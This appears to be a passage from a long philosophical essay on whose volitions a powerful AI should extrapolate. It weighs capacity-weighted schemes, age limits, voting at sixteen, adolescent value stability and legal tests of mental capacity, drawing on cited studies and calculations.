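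The natural repair is to choose a group of educated people that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that other differences could remain, including some that nobody can test for or has even thought of. For example, he suggests that highly educated people might be more sexually frustrated and would govern with an irrational puritanism. He does not claim that this is true, only that a citizen could reasonably suspect some hidden difference like it, and that this suspicion is enough to defeat the justification. Ingham and Wiens generalise the objection by comparing it to selection bias, since competent voters may be more likely than others to have traits that make them vote badly.

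Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection, and that concern for fair procedures does not lead to equal votes for everyone. Estlund partly agrees. He concedes that his argument can't be used to defend equal voting either, and that it is in tension with his own willingness to exclude children.

Extrapolation might remove many of the biases that worry Estlund, since the AI would correct the false beliefs behind them. But it would not stop the weights from favouring one group over another when the groups want different things. Suppose that 500 people with good schooling have an average score of 0.9, and 500 with poor schooling have an average of 0.75 because the tests reward fluent explanation. Under straight-line weighting, the well-schooled half has 54.5% of the influence. If the two halves want different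 futures, a tie is broken in favour of people who were already better off.

### A score without a unit or a ceiling

Reflective capacity has no agreed unit. Tests may show that Leila has more of it than Theo without showing that she has nearly twice as much, but a straight-line weighting depends on that ratio. No experiment would show which scale is right, and the choice of scale changes the weights. In the example of 1,000 people, squaring everyone's score keeps the ranking the same but lowers the middle group's share from 11.5% to 8.4%. Taking square roots instead raises it to 13.2%.

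A threshold scheme mostly avoids this difficulty. The AI only needs to tell who is above the line, and squaring all the scores and the cut-off wouldn't change who that is. Both kinds of scheme need a rule for combining different abilities, since Walter cares steadily but reasons poorly, while a clever wanton does the reverse. Reflective capacity is also different from the voter competence that Mulligan says can be measured without an objective standard of correctness. By competence he means the chance of reaching a right answer that all the voters are looking for.

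The scale has no natural top either. Scores run from 0 to 1 only because the designer has decided what 1 means. Suppose drugs or implants allow 100 people to reach a score of 10, and they join the original thousand. Under the straight line, those 100 people outweigh everyone else by 1,000 to 915. Redefining their score as 1 does not help, because everyone else's score then falls to a tenth of what it was. Mulligan's formula also has no upper limit, and it would give a doctor who was right 99.9% of the time as much weight as seventeen interns.

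Kagan accepts that there could be superior beings with a higher status than ours and finds the possibility humbling but tolerable. It is harder to tolerate if those beings also decide what an AI does with everybody else. Mill's limit would hold the hundred to just under half of the total weight, while a cap at a score of 1 would reduce them to about 10%.

But anyone who proposes a cap must explain why going from 0.4 to 0.8 increases a person's influence while going from 1 to 10 does not. This is Arneson's objection about height again. The best available answer, as with a threshold, is that some amount of capacity is enough. But if caring about something is enough, Theo and Walter already have full weight, and weighting people by degree makes little difference.

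### Counting the same weakness twice

Yudkowsky's rules about spread already give less influence to people who are hard to predict. In the earlier illustration, the adult gets 0.8 and the teenager 0.4. Suppose the designer also weights them by capacity, with 1 for the adult and 0.75 for the teenager. The teenager's influence falls to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, which is three-eighths of the adult's instead of half. If she scores lower on capacity mainly because her values are still unsettled, the AI has reduced her influence twice for the same reason.

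A defender of capacity weights can reply that they would reduce the influence of the dogmatist, who is unaffected by the rule about spread because he is easy to predict. To use weights only for this purpose, the designer would have to apply them only to the part of low capacity that does not already show up as spread or muddle, and nobody has worked out how to separate that part from the rest.

A fixed weight is also the same for a person on every question, whereas spread varies by question. A weight of 0.4 cuts Theo's influence on cruelty to dogs, where he is very predictable, by the same proportion as his influence on taxes. The effect is worse for Mina, whose influence against a policy that left her in chronic pain falls from 0.98 to 0.049 when the AI multiplies it by her capacity score of 0.05. Yet her inability to reflect gives the AI no reason to doubt that she would object.

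The rules about spread are optional, and a designer who dropped them could use capacity weights without counting anything twice. Mina's objection to the pain would still get a twentieth of the weight of an adult's.

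## Adolescents and the age of majority

A designer who finds capacity scores insulting or unreliable could use an older method, an age limit. It requires no examination of individuals and treats all fifteen-year-olds alike. A limit of eighteen would exclude about 2.4 billion people, close to 30% of everyone alive and far more than any plausible test for dementia or mania would exclude.

### How eighteen became the usual line

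*Glanvill*, a treatise on English law from the late 1180s, describes several ways of coming of age. The heir to a knight's land came of age at twenty-one and the heir to an ordinary farm at fifteen. For a townsman's son the test was capacity rather than age: he had to be able to count money, measure cloth and manage his father's business. Historians usually explain the knight's higher age by the strength he needed to fight in armour. Twenty-one gradually became the general rule, and it still applied to shopkeepers and seamstresses long after people had stopped fighting in armour.

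In 1967 a British committee chaired by the judge John Latey recommended that people should be able to make contracts and marry without permission at eighteen. Parliament agreed in 1969 and also lowered the voting age to eighteen. The United States lowered its voting age to eighteen by constitutional amendment in 1971, when it was conscripting men for the Vietnam War who were too young to vote. The argument for letting conscripts vote was about fairness and did not depend on how well they reasoned.

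Most countries now use eighteen for most purposes. But Mata notes in *What is the UK voting age and could it lower to 16?* that people in Britain can consent to sex at sixteen and learn to drive at seventeen. Americans can usually drive before they can vote, and have to wait until twenty-one to buy alcohol. Separate ages make sense because the acts call for different abilities and go wrong in different ways. Helping to set the aims of a very powerful AI is not much like any of these acts. Voting resembles it most, but medical consent is better evidence of how well a young person can think through a decision.

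### Gillick and the mature minor

English law also allows exceptions for individual children. In 1980 the health department advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to a girl under sixteen without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under that age, went to court to stop this. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her three to two in 1985. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind. The test has no minimum age and applies to one decision at a time. A girl of thirteen may be "Gillick competent" to have a broken finger set but not to choose between two kinds of heart surgery.

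Some American states have similar rules for "mature minors". In *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987), an osteopath had treated a seventeen-year-old's back pain without asking her parents. The Supreme Court of Tennessee accepted that she could consent, and adopted an old common-law guide called the rule of sevens. A child under seven has no capacity. A court presumes that a child from seven to fourteen lacks capacity and that a minor from fourteen onwards has it, but evidence about the individual can overturn either presumption.

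An AI could work in the same way, starting from Theo's age and changing its answer if evidence about his mind justified it. But human judgements of children's maturity would be a poor model. Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, cite research showing that doctors tend to find a child competent when the child's decision matches their own view of the child's interests. An AI that learned from such judgements would judge children mature mainly when they agreed with adults.

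The courts have also kept the power to overrule a competent minor. In 1992 the Court of Appeal authorised treatment for W, a sixteen-year-old with anorexia, against her wishes. It held that her consent could make treatment lawful but that her refusal did not bind the court. A minor's consent therefore has more legal force than her refusal, whereas Yudkowsky's optional rules protect a "don't" better than a "do this". The rules differ because the judges feared that W would die, while Yudkowsky fears that an AI will misunderstand people and act anyway. A designer who adopts the Gillick test has no reason to give refusals less weight than consent.

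### Voting at sixteen

In 2007, Austria lowered the voting age to sixteen for all elections. Malta has done the same, and *Studying politics at the local level in Germany* counts eleven German states that have lowered theirs since the late 1990s. Scotland and Wales let sixteen-year-olds vote for their own parliaments and councils.

The Representation of the People Bill would extend this to every election in the United Kingdom. Under the plans in the UK government's *Votes at 16* (2026), people could register from fourteen, so that nobody would miss an election held just after their sixteenth birthday. Sixteen-year-olds could also donate to political parties but could not stand for Parliament until eighteen. The House of Commons passed the bill in September 2026. In late November the House of Lords still had committee amendments to consider, including *Amendment 251 to Representation of the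 People Bill* (UK Parliament), which would require a review of how well new voters understand the voting system.

Two peers proposed changing the bill's voting age from sixteen to seventeen to probe why the government had chosen sixteen, according to the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* reports that the minister said in the debate that sixteen was the right age and would match the rule in Scotland and Wales. Matching a neighbour is a sensible reason for picking one age among several, but it does not explain what changes at sixteen.

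Austria offers evidence on how sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds vote once they are allowed to. *Voting at 16* (Wagner, Johann and Kritzinger 2012) used a survey of 805 people from the weeks before the 2009 European election, 263 of them aged between sixteen and twenty-five. On average, under-eighteens put their likelihood of voting at 5.91 out of 10, compared with 7.38 for people over thirty. The under-eighteens' interest in politics was not unusually low. They were somewhat worse at placing parties from left to right, though the survey tested this with only one question. They picked parties whose positions matched their own views about as well as older voters did.

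Their modest intentions to vote were a poor guide to their behaviour. Zeglovits and Aichholzer (2014), in *Are People More Inclined to Vote at 16 than at 18?*, checked official electoral lists instead of asking people. In Vienna's 2010 election, 64.2% of sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds voted, compared with 56.3% of first-time voters aged eighteen to twenty. In the town of Krems in 2012, the figures were 56.3% and 46.3%. A likely reason is that most sixteen-year-olds still live at home and go to school, while people a few years older are moving out and starting jobs.

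Later Austrian research is also mostly favourable, but Zeglovits (2026), in *Voting at 16*, points out that most of it comes from the first decade. Schools prepared the early cohorts with lessons and mock elections, which may explain some of the success, though they reached young people in vocational training less often.

Turnout hardly matters here, because an AI would extrapolate Leila's volition whether or not she voted. The finding about vote choice matters more, because it suggests that sixteen-year-olds can connect what they care about with the options available. It doesn't show whether they have thought hard about what they care about, or will still care about it at thirty.

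Lowering the voting age to sixteen has not affected election outcomes, according to a House of Commons Library research summary reported in *UK to lower voting age to 16 in landmark electoral reform* (Tabahriti and Muvija M, 2025). This evidence also comes from a small change to the electorate. The British bill would add about 1.7 million people to an electorate of nearly fifty million. Including every child in an extrapolation base would add 2.4 billion people to fewer than six billion adults, and could easily affect the outcome.

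### Reasoning and self-restraint

In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,200 people aged ten to thirty in eleven countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya and Sweden. They measured cognitive capacity with tests of memory and verbal fluency, such as repeating a string of digits backwards. They assessed psychosocial maturity by combining measures of resistance to peer pressure, willingness to wait for a larger reward, learning to avoid bad bets in a card game, and pausing before the first move in a puzzle.

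Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age ten and changed little after about sixteen, while psychosocial maturity went on rising beyond eighteen. The cognitive pattern appeared in nearly every country, but the psychosocial pattern varied a lot, and in Jordan and Kenya psychosocial maturity had no significant relation to age. Age accounted for only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity across the whole sample, which means many fourteen-year-olds must have shown more self-restraint than many adults. Icenogle and colleagues recommend a legal boundary of sixteen for decisions that people can make calmly, and eighteen or later for decisions where pressure or excitement is likely to distort their judgement.

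Executive function, the abilities people use to keep a goal in mind and override impulses, seems to mature slightly later. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged eight to thirty-five and seventeen tasks. Accuracy improved by an average of 0.14 standard deviations a year between the ages of ten and fifteen, or about 0.7 over the five years. Improvement then slowed, and performance reached adult levels between eighteen and twenty.

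Much of this evidence compares people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations can be mistaken for effects of growing up. *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries* (Folker, Bertrand and colleagues, 2025) instead followed 1,093 people, testing them at about ten, fourteen, seventeen and twenty-one, although the pandemic prevented some sites from completing the last round. Performance improved on average, but starting levels and rates of improvement differed substantially between sites, so a single worldwide age of majority would fit some places better than others.

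In a 2014 study, Hein and colleagues interviewed 161 Dutch patients aged six to eighteen who were eligible for real clinical research, and assessed the four abilities that Appelbaum and Grisso identified. Children aged 11.2 years and over were generally competent to decide whether to take part, and those aged 9.6 and under generally were not. Riskier or more complicated studies did not seem to require an older child. Experts set the standard for competence, so these ages depend partly on how much understanding they considered enough.

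These ages conflict less than they seem to, because the Dutch children had a clear explanation, time to think and parents to talk to, while many of the laboratory tasks rewarded speed or suppressing an impulse. Extrapolation is supposed to provide even better conditions than the Dutch hospitals did. The AI would imagine Leila with as much time as she needed and no friends egging her on, so the findings on calm reasoning are much more relevant to her case than those on self-restraint. On that evidence, she is at or near an adult level, and Theo is just below the range where the Dutch children began to qualify.

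Impatience is an awkward exception. If Leila prefers a small reward now to a large one next year, more time to think might change her mind, or she might keep her preference because she cares less about next year than an adult would. An AI would have to decide whether her preference reflects a lapse in self-control or one of her values.

None of these studies tested reflective capacity itself, and a clever wanton could do well at repeating digits backwards. Hein and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they suggest that children may reason competently from "immature values" that they will later give up.

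### How long adolescents' values last

Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires about how much someone cares about things like helping others, following rules or having an exciting life. To find out whether values last, they calculate rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at two times. A correlation of 1 means everyone has kept the same position relative to their peers, and 0 means the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones.

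Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, questioned 465 students four times between ages fifteen and eighteen. Over three years, the stability of their values ranged from 0.30 for freedom to choose one's own actions to 0.56 for obeying rules. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, followed 270 people from age twenty to twenty-eight and found average correlations of 0.69 and 0.77 over successive four-year intervals.

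The invented influence formula from the discussion of extrapolation, 2p − 1, gives an idea of what these correlations could mean for an AI. Let p be the chance that someone who now cares more than average about a value will still do so at the later date. If the scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r, then:

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| | r | p | Influence, 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
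| Ages 15 to 18, choosing one's own actions | 0.30 | 60% | 0.19 |
| Ages 15 to 18, obeying rules | 0.56 | 69% | 0.38 |
| Ages 20 to 24, average value | 0.69 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ages 24 to 28, average value | 0.77 | 78% | 0.56 |

If an AI had only a questionnaire to go on, it would give a fifteen-year-old's answers between a third and two-thirds of the weight of a twenty-four-year-old's. Reading the whole mind should work much better than a questionnaire for both of them.

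Uncertainty declines somewhat unevenly with age. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) measured the values of 382 children at age ten and again two years later, and found correlations between 0.39 and 0.77. These look higher than the figures for fifteen-year-olds, but the interval was shorter and the calculation removed measurement error, which makes correlations larger. Adults' values change too. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Germans who were about twenty-eight at the start had a correlation of only 0.55 for openness to change over three and a half years, about the same as the most stable value among the teenagers.

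Political attitudes also become less extreme and more stable with age, according to *Political attitudes in adolescence and emerging adulthood* (Rekker, Keijsers and colleagues, 2015), which studied 1,302 Dutch people between twelve and thirty-one. Opposition to economic redistribution and multiculturalism was greater around late adolescence. An AI that read a seventeen-year-old's mind and took her politics at face value might therefore preserve views she would otherwise outgrow.

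The most direct evidence on adult outcomes comes from *Anticipating their future*, which uses a national British sample. Adolescents said how much they expected work, family, civic responsibility and other things to matter to them later, and their answers predicted what they did as adults in the same areas. This is encouraging for extrapolation, because the teenagers were already extrapolating a little themselves. But behaviour is an imperfect sign of values, since people may volunteer because they care about their town or because a friend asked them to. Studies over much longer periods often measure something other than values or behaviour. In *Sixteen going on sixty six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) followed 1,795 Americans for fifty years after adolescence, but compared their personality traits.

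None of these correlations distinguishes changes Leila would endorse from changes that merely happen to her, such as growing cynical after repeated disappointments.

### Everyone gets a turn, unless there is only one

Defenders of age limits on voting have a good answer to the charge of discrimination. Denying the vote to women or the poor divides people into permanent groups, but everyone who grows up passes through childhood. Each person spends eighteen years without a vote and the rest of their life with one, so an age limit treats everyone alike in the long run. The argument does not cover children who die young, but it works well for most people in most democracies.

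It works because elections repeat. If a country votes every five years and the voting age is eighteen, people cast their first vote between eighteen and twenty-three, and on average at about twenty and a half.

Suppose an AI reads everyone's mind once, on a snapshot date, and excludes anyone under eighteen. Theo is nine on that date. Turning eighteen will not give him a say, because the people who were already adults will have settled the AI's aims. He will live under those aims for perhaps seventy years without ever having counted. For the 2.4 billion people in his position, the age limit is a permanent exclusion by date of birth. Here the lifetime argument counts against the age limit, because the limit takes away lifetime equality.

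### Repeated readings

One remedy is to repeat the reading of people's minds at intervals, as Moret's continuing process would. With a reading every five years and a minimum age of eighteen, Theo would join at the third reading, when he was nineteen. The lifetime argument would then hold again, provided that something was still left to decide after the early readings. In the ten years before Theo joined, an AI might do a great deal that nobody could undo, and in CEV the first participants could also cancel the later readings.

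By the time Theo is nineteen, an AI that follows the volitions of adults will have influenced his schooling, his friendships and what he thinks is normal. His approval of the AI's aims would be weak evidence that those aims are right for him, since the AI helped to produce that approval. Parents and governments influence children's values too, but no parent has had that kind of power over an entire generation.

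A designer could forbid irreversible decisions until everyone alive on the first date had turned eighteen. That would take eighteen years, and many of the oldest people in the base would die in that time.

### Extrapolating children to adulthood

The designer could avoid the wait by including Theo at once and extrapolating him to adulthood. Yudkowsky considers requiring this kind of growth for unusual minds. Extrapolation suits adolescents much better than infants. Leila has already rejected some of what her parents taught her, so the AI could use her own judgements to extrapolate the remaining years.

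But growing up removes some things worth keeping. In the 2026 study by Vecchione and colleagues, excitement and pleasure became relatively less important to students between the ages of fifteen and eighteen. If the AI consults only the adults whom teenagers would become, it will hear less about excitement, and adults' memories of being fifteen are unreliable. Any future with children will contain fifteen-year-olds. It would be better to extrapolate Leila both as a well-informed fifteen-year-old and as an adult, and to treat their differences as part of the spread in her volition.

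### Votes held by parents

The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents should vote on behalf of their children until the children come of age. He hoped this would make governments in countries with low birth rates pay more attention to families. Members of the German parliament proposed similar plans in 2003 and 2008, without success. In the usual version, parents share each child's vote equally, so a mother and father of four would have three votes each and their childless neighbour would have one.

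Fishkin objects to extra votes for parents because everyone who chooses for a community is entitled to an equal say, and that objection applies here too. A more basic difficulty for an AI is that a proxy vote is meant for a child who can't use a ballot paper sensibly, and extrapolation doesn't need Theo to fill one in. If his parents hold his share, the AI gives more weight to two volitions it has already counted.

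Parents are also less reliable interpreters of their children than they might expect. Hein and colleagues found only moderate agreement between parents and the standard test when parents judged their children competent. Zeglovits reports that in Austria, parents had less influence on teenagers' political interest after the teenagers got the vote, and schools had more. Children in care may have no parent who could act for them, so the British bill gives them a separate way to register.

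The proposal makes most sense for Mina, who has no views for a proxy to override. For older children, a better model is Hein and colleagues' recommendation for medical research, which would require both the child and the parents to consent from the age of twelve. The parents can protect the child from a bad decision, but they cannot consent in the child's place.

### Being at the beginning of a life

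The discussion so far has treated age only as a sign of something else. In the 2013 paper *On Becoming an Adult*, the philosopher Andrew Franklin-Hall argues that a person's stage of life can matter in its own right. Even if two people have the same psychological abilities, it may be right to overrule one for her own good and wrong to overrule the other, because one is at the beginning of life and the other is in the middle.

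Suppose a man of forty reasons no better than Leila does. Most people would still let him spend his savings foolishly, but would stop Leila from leaving school to spend hers the same way. A pure capacity test can't explain this difference, but Franklin-Hall's view can, and on that view it need not be prejudice. The man is already leading his life, and if others take it over, he loses part of the only adulthood he will have, while Leila is still preparing for hers. The same argument protects adults with mild intellectual disabilities, who would probably fall below a capacity threshold high enough to exclude most fifteen-year-olds.

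Franklin-Hall's argument, however, is about when to override people for their own good, and joining the extrapolation base does not give Leila the power to leave school. An AI could include her volition on equal terms and still leave her parents in charge of her bedtime. The argument also relies on teenagers later gaining the control that others withhold from them. If the AI settles its aims on a snapshot date, Leila never gains that control over them. Her stage of life then becomes a reason to include her, since most of her life is still to come.

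### Asking minors what they value

Projects that collect public views for AI systems have so far mostly avoided the issue by recruiting adults. For *Collective Constitutional AI* in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations and opinions about chatbots, drew on 1,500 people in 75 countries, recruited from a commercial survey panel that accepts only people aged eighteen and over. Any later project that recruits from such a panel adopts the same age limit, even if its team hasn't considered it.

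Consent complicates research with minors, but researchers deal with it routinely. Folker and colleagues tested ten-year-olds in seven countries, with permission from parents and agreement from children at every site. Vecchione and colleagues gave children of the same age a questionnaire about their values. With her parents' permission, a team could ask Leila what she thinks a chatbot should refuse to do, then compare her answers with those she gives at eighteen.

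## How clinicians and courts test an adult's capacity

Most legal systems presume that people who have come of age are mature enough to make their own decisions. Doctors and judges can still find that an adult lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. They have long made such findings, and researchers have measured how often those findings agree. A designer who wanted to exclude adults with low reflective capacity from an AI's target would face a similar but harder task, because reflective capacity has no established test.

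### Diagnosis, outcome and function

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, compared three ways to test capacity. A status test depends on whether the person belongs to a group, such as people with schizophrenia. An outcome test depends on what the person decides, so a patient might fail by refusing treatment that most people would accept. A functional test assesses how the person makes the decision.

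An English case from 1993 shows how much the choice of test matters. The patient, whom the court called C, was sixty-eight, had paranoid schizophrenia and lived in a secure hospital. He believed he had once had a great international career as a doctor. When he developed gangrene in his foot, he refused an amputation, although a surgeon put his chance of surviving without one at 15%. He would have failed a test based on diagnosis and probably one based on outcome. The judge found that C had taken in the information, believed it and weighed it, and ruled that the hospital could not amputate without his consent. Less drastic treatment had already averted the immediate danger, and he survived with both legs.

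A test by diagnosis would misjudge many people like C. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) reports that roughly half of patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia have an impairment in at least one of the relevant abilities, compared with 20% to 25% of those admitted with depression. A test by outcome is flawed for a different reason, because it lets patients decide for themselves only as long as they agree with their doctors.

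### The functional test, step by step

Parliament adopted the functional test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Suppose an eye surgeon offers to remove a cataract from Walter, who has moderate Alzheimer's disease. Under the Act, she must assume that he has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it. Before concluding that he can't decide, she must take all practicable steps to help him decide, such as seeing him in a quiet room, using a drawing of an eye and asking his daughter to sit with him. She also can't treat him as incapable merely because he makes an unwise choice, such as putting up with blurred vision to avoid a day in hospital.

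The surgeon then asks whether Walter can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, he is unable to decide if he can't do one or more of these things. He does not have to remember the conversation the next day, because retaining the information briefly can be enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of having the operation, refusing it or putting off the decision.

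Even if Walter can't decide, he lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain, which may be temporary. A man who can't decide because his brother is bullying him does not lack capacity in this sense. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that assessors should ask about the person's ability first and the impairment second, which makes it harder to assume incapacity from a diagnosis. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also forbids anyone to infer incapacity merely from age or appearance. If the question reaches a court, the judge decides it on the balance of probabilities, which means incapacity need only be more likely than not.

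A finding of incapacity covers one decision at one time. Walter might be unable to decide whether to sell his house but able to decide about cataract surgery the same afternoon. If he lacks capacity to decide about the surgery, the surgeon must act in his best interests and consider his past and present wishes, his feelings and the values that would probably have influenced his decision. A threshold scheme for an AI would treat him more harshly, because if he failed the test, his wants wouldn't count at all.

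No adult could pass a literal version of the Act's test for deciding an AI's aims, because nobody understands the reasonably foreseeable consequences of that decision when the system is far more capable than any human. In ordinary cases, English judges avoid impossible standards by asking only whether the person understands the salient details. If the AI extrapolates people's volitions, a person might need to understand very little, because the AI would work out the consequences itself.

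### How far assessors agree

The best-known aid to these judgements is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured interview that takes about twenty minutes. The interviewer explains the patient's illness, the proposed treatment and the alternatives, and asks the patient to repeat the main points in their own words. The interviewer also asks whether the patient thinks the information applies to them, how they compare the options and what they choose, then scores each of the four abilities that Appelbaum and Grisso identified. The scores have no pass mark, so the doctor still has to combine them with other evidence to decide whether the patient has capacity.

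Doctors who work without such a structure can disagree badly. Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease*, showed five doctors videotaped interviews with 16 healthy older people and 29 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. All five had experience of assessing people with dementia. Their agreement was 98% for the healthy people but only 56% for the patients, and doctors who tossed coins would agree half the time. Researchers allow for such luck with a statistic called kappa:

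κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.14 for the patients, but Appelbaum reports that simply giving doctors the legal standards raised it to 0.46 in one set of studies.

A structured interview seems to help much more. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (Cairns, Maddock and colleagues, 2005), two interviewers assessed the same 55 patients at a London hospital, one to seven days apart. Both used the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview, and they agreed about capacity in 91% of patients. Each found that about 45% lacked capacity, so they would have agreed on about 51% by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.82.

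Cairns and colleagues also sent transcripts to four senior clinicians. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.60 when they had only a transcript and 0.84 when they also had a short summary of the patient's history. The extra context may have helped them interpret what patients said. But the summaries described previous psychiatric care and the risk of harm, so the clinicians may have agreed partly because the same alarming facts influenced all of them. When they discussed the cases they had disagreed on, they found that some had accepted brief insight as evidence of capacity, while others had treated any serious inconsistency as a failure. They also thought they had probably favoured patients who agreed to treatment, which would mean they judged capacity partly by the decision itself, as the outcome test does.

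Later work supports structured assessment. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024), five specialists held unstructured interviews with 34 outpatients who had schizophrenia, and their ratings varied greatly. Scores on two standardised scales were much more consistent with each other. However, each specialist asked about a medical decision from their own field, so some of the variation may reflect real differences in a patient's capacity between decisions, since a patient could understand an anaesthetic better than a psychiatric drug.

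Most assessments still take place without such tools. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) reports that only 4% of psychiatrists use instruments like the MacCAT-T, and that assessors tend to underestimate capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease and overestimate it in people with milder impairments. That pattern would make sense if assessors were reacting to the diagnosis.

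### AI systems as assessors

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) compared the recommendations of three language models with those of a hospital board of three specialists. The models received the relevant legal provisions and written summaries of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. Gemini 3 Pro matched the board most often, in 86.3% of cases. Recommending full guardianship every time would have matched it in 65.8%. Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 across the three models. In a repeat test a month later, the models gave the same answer as before at least 94% of the time.

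The models did worst on people who were old, disabled or seriously ill but still had some ability to manage their affairs. Turkish law lets such people request a guardian for themselves. They identified only 29.6% of these cases and usually recommended full guardianship instead. The summaries did not mention whether anyone had requested a guardian, which explains some of the errors. Aydogan and colleagues suspect that the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people had kept.

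The board may have done the same. It recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia, so a model could match its recommendations very often by looking for the word "dementia". High agreement with experts is reassuring only if the experts applied the functional test. Otherwise, an AI trained on their verdicts might learn a status test and apply it far more consistently than any doctor would.

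In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) compared 35 physicians and psychologists with seven language models and found a related problem in decisions about support for people with neurodevelopmental disorders. In both groups, ratings of how well people functioned were not significantly associated with decisions about who was eligible for support. The models' self-reported intellectual humility was higher than the experts', but it was unrelated to how consistent the models' decisions were. Eligibility for support is a different question from capacity, but both require the assessor to turn a description of someone's abilities into a yes or a no.

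### Excluding 95 people to keep out 45

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 people have capacity and 50 lack it, and that a test is right 90% of the time for both groups. It correctly excludes 45 of the 50 people who lack capacity, but wrongly excludes 95 of the 950 who have it. So 68% of the 140 people it excludes have capacity. At the same rates, testing about 5.6 billion adults would wrongly exclude about 530 million.

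The proportion of people who lack capacity matters as much as the accuracy of the test. With this test, wrongful exclusions outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than one person in ten lacks capacity. Sessums and colleagues, in *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (2011), reviewed 43 studies and found incapacity in about a quarter of medical inpatients but only 2.8% of healthy older people. In the healthy older group, the test would wrongly exclude about 97 people for every 25 it correctly excluded.

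Studies suggest that doctors often fail to recognise when a patient lacks capacity. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) compared the judgments of experienced hospital clinicians with those of a senior psychiatrist. The clinicians recognised 96.5% of the patients who had capacity in the psychiatrist's view, but only 57.1% of those who lacked it, though the second figure is based on only fourteen patients. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, a guide for doctors, cites an analysis of eight studies in which physicians identified only 42% of the patients who lacked capacity. The presumption of capacity probably contributes to this, since a doctor with no reason to doubt a patient's capacity doesn't investigate it.

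The table shows the average results of four procedures for the same 1,000 people. In the third, each person takes the 90% test twice and loses their place only if they fail both times. The errors in the two tests are independent. In the fourth, relatives or doctors raise doubts about 55 people who have capacity and 45 who lack it, and only those 100 take the test.

| Procedure | Wrongly excluded, out of 950 | Correctly excluded, out of 50 |
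|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the 90% test once | 95 | 45 |
| Clinicians with the accuracy Fassassi and colleagues found | 33.3 | 28.6 |
| Everyone takes the 90% test twice | 9.5 | 40.5 |
| Only people in doubt take the 90% test | 5.5 | 40.5 |

Presuming capacity and testing only in cases of doubt therefore avoids most wrongful exclusions, even though the test is no more accurate. Repeating the test does too, and Appelbaum recommends at least two evaluations at different times where possible. The calculation for two tests is optimistic, however, because the same person may fail both for the same bad reason. In one case that Cairns and colleagues describe, the clinicians could not tell whether a patient's odd phrasing came from illness or from speaking English as a second language, and a second interview in English might not have helped.

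An AI could examine everybody, but it would lose the advantage of testing only people whose capacity is already in doubt. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* describes one possible way to screen people with little effort. A statistical model estimated the risk of impaired capacity from the records of 51,195 patients, using details such as vital signs and how they arrived at hospital. Doctors can use such a model to decide whom to interview. Excluding people on its estimates alone would abandon the functional test, because nobody would have asked the patients anything.

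The original test is better than including everyone only if wrongly including a person who lacks capacity is at least 95/45, or about 2.1, times as bad as wrongly excluding one who has it. That is hard to believe for an AI's extrapolation base, because adding one person hardly dilutes anyone else's share.

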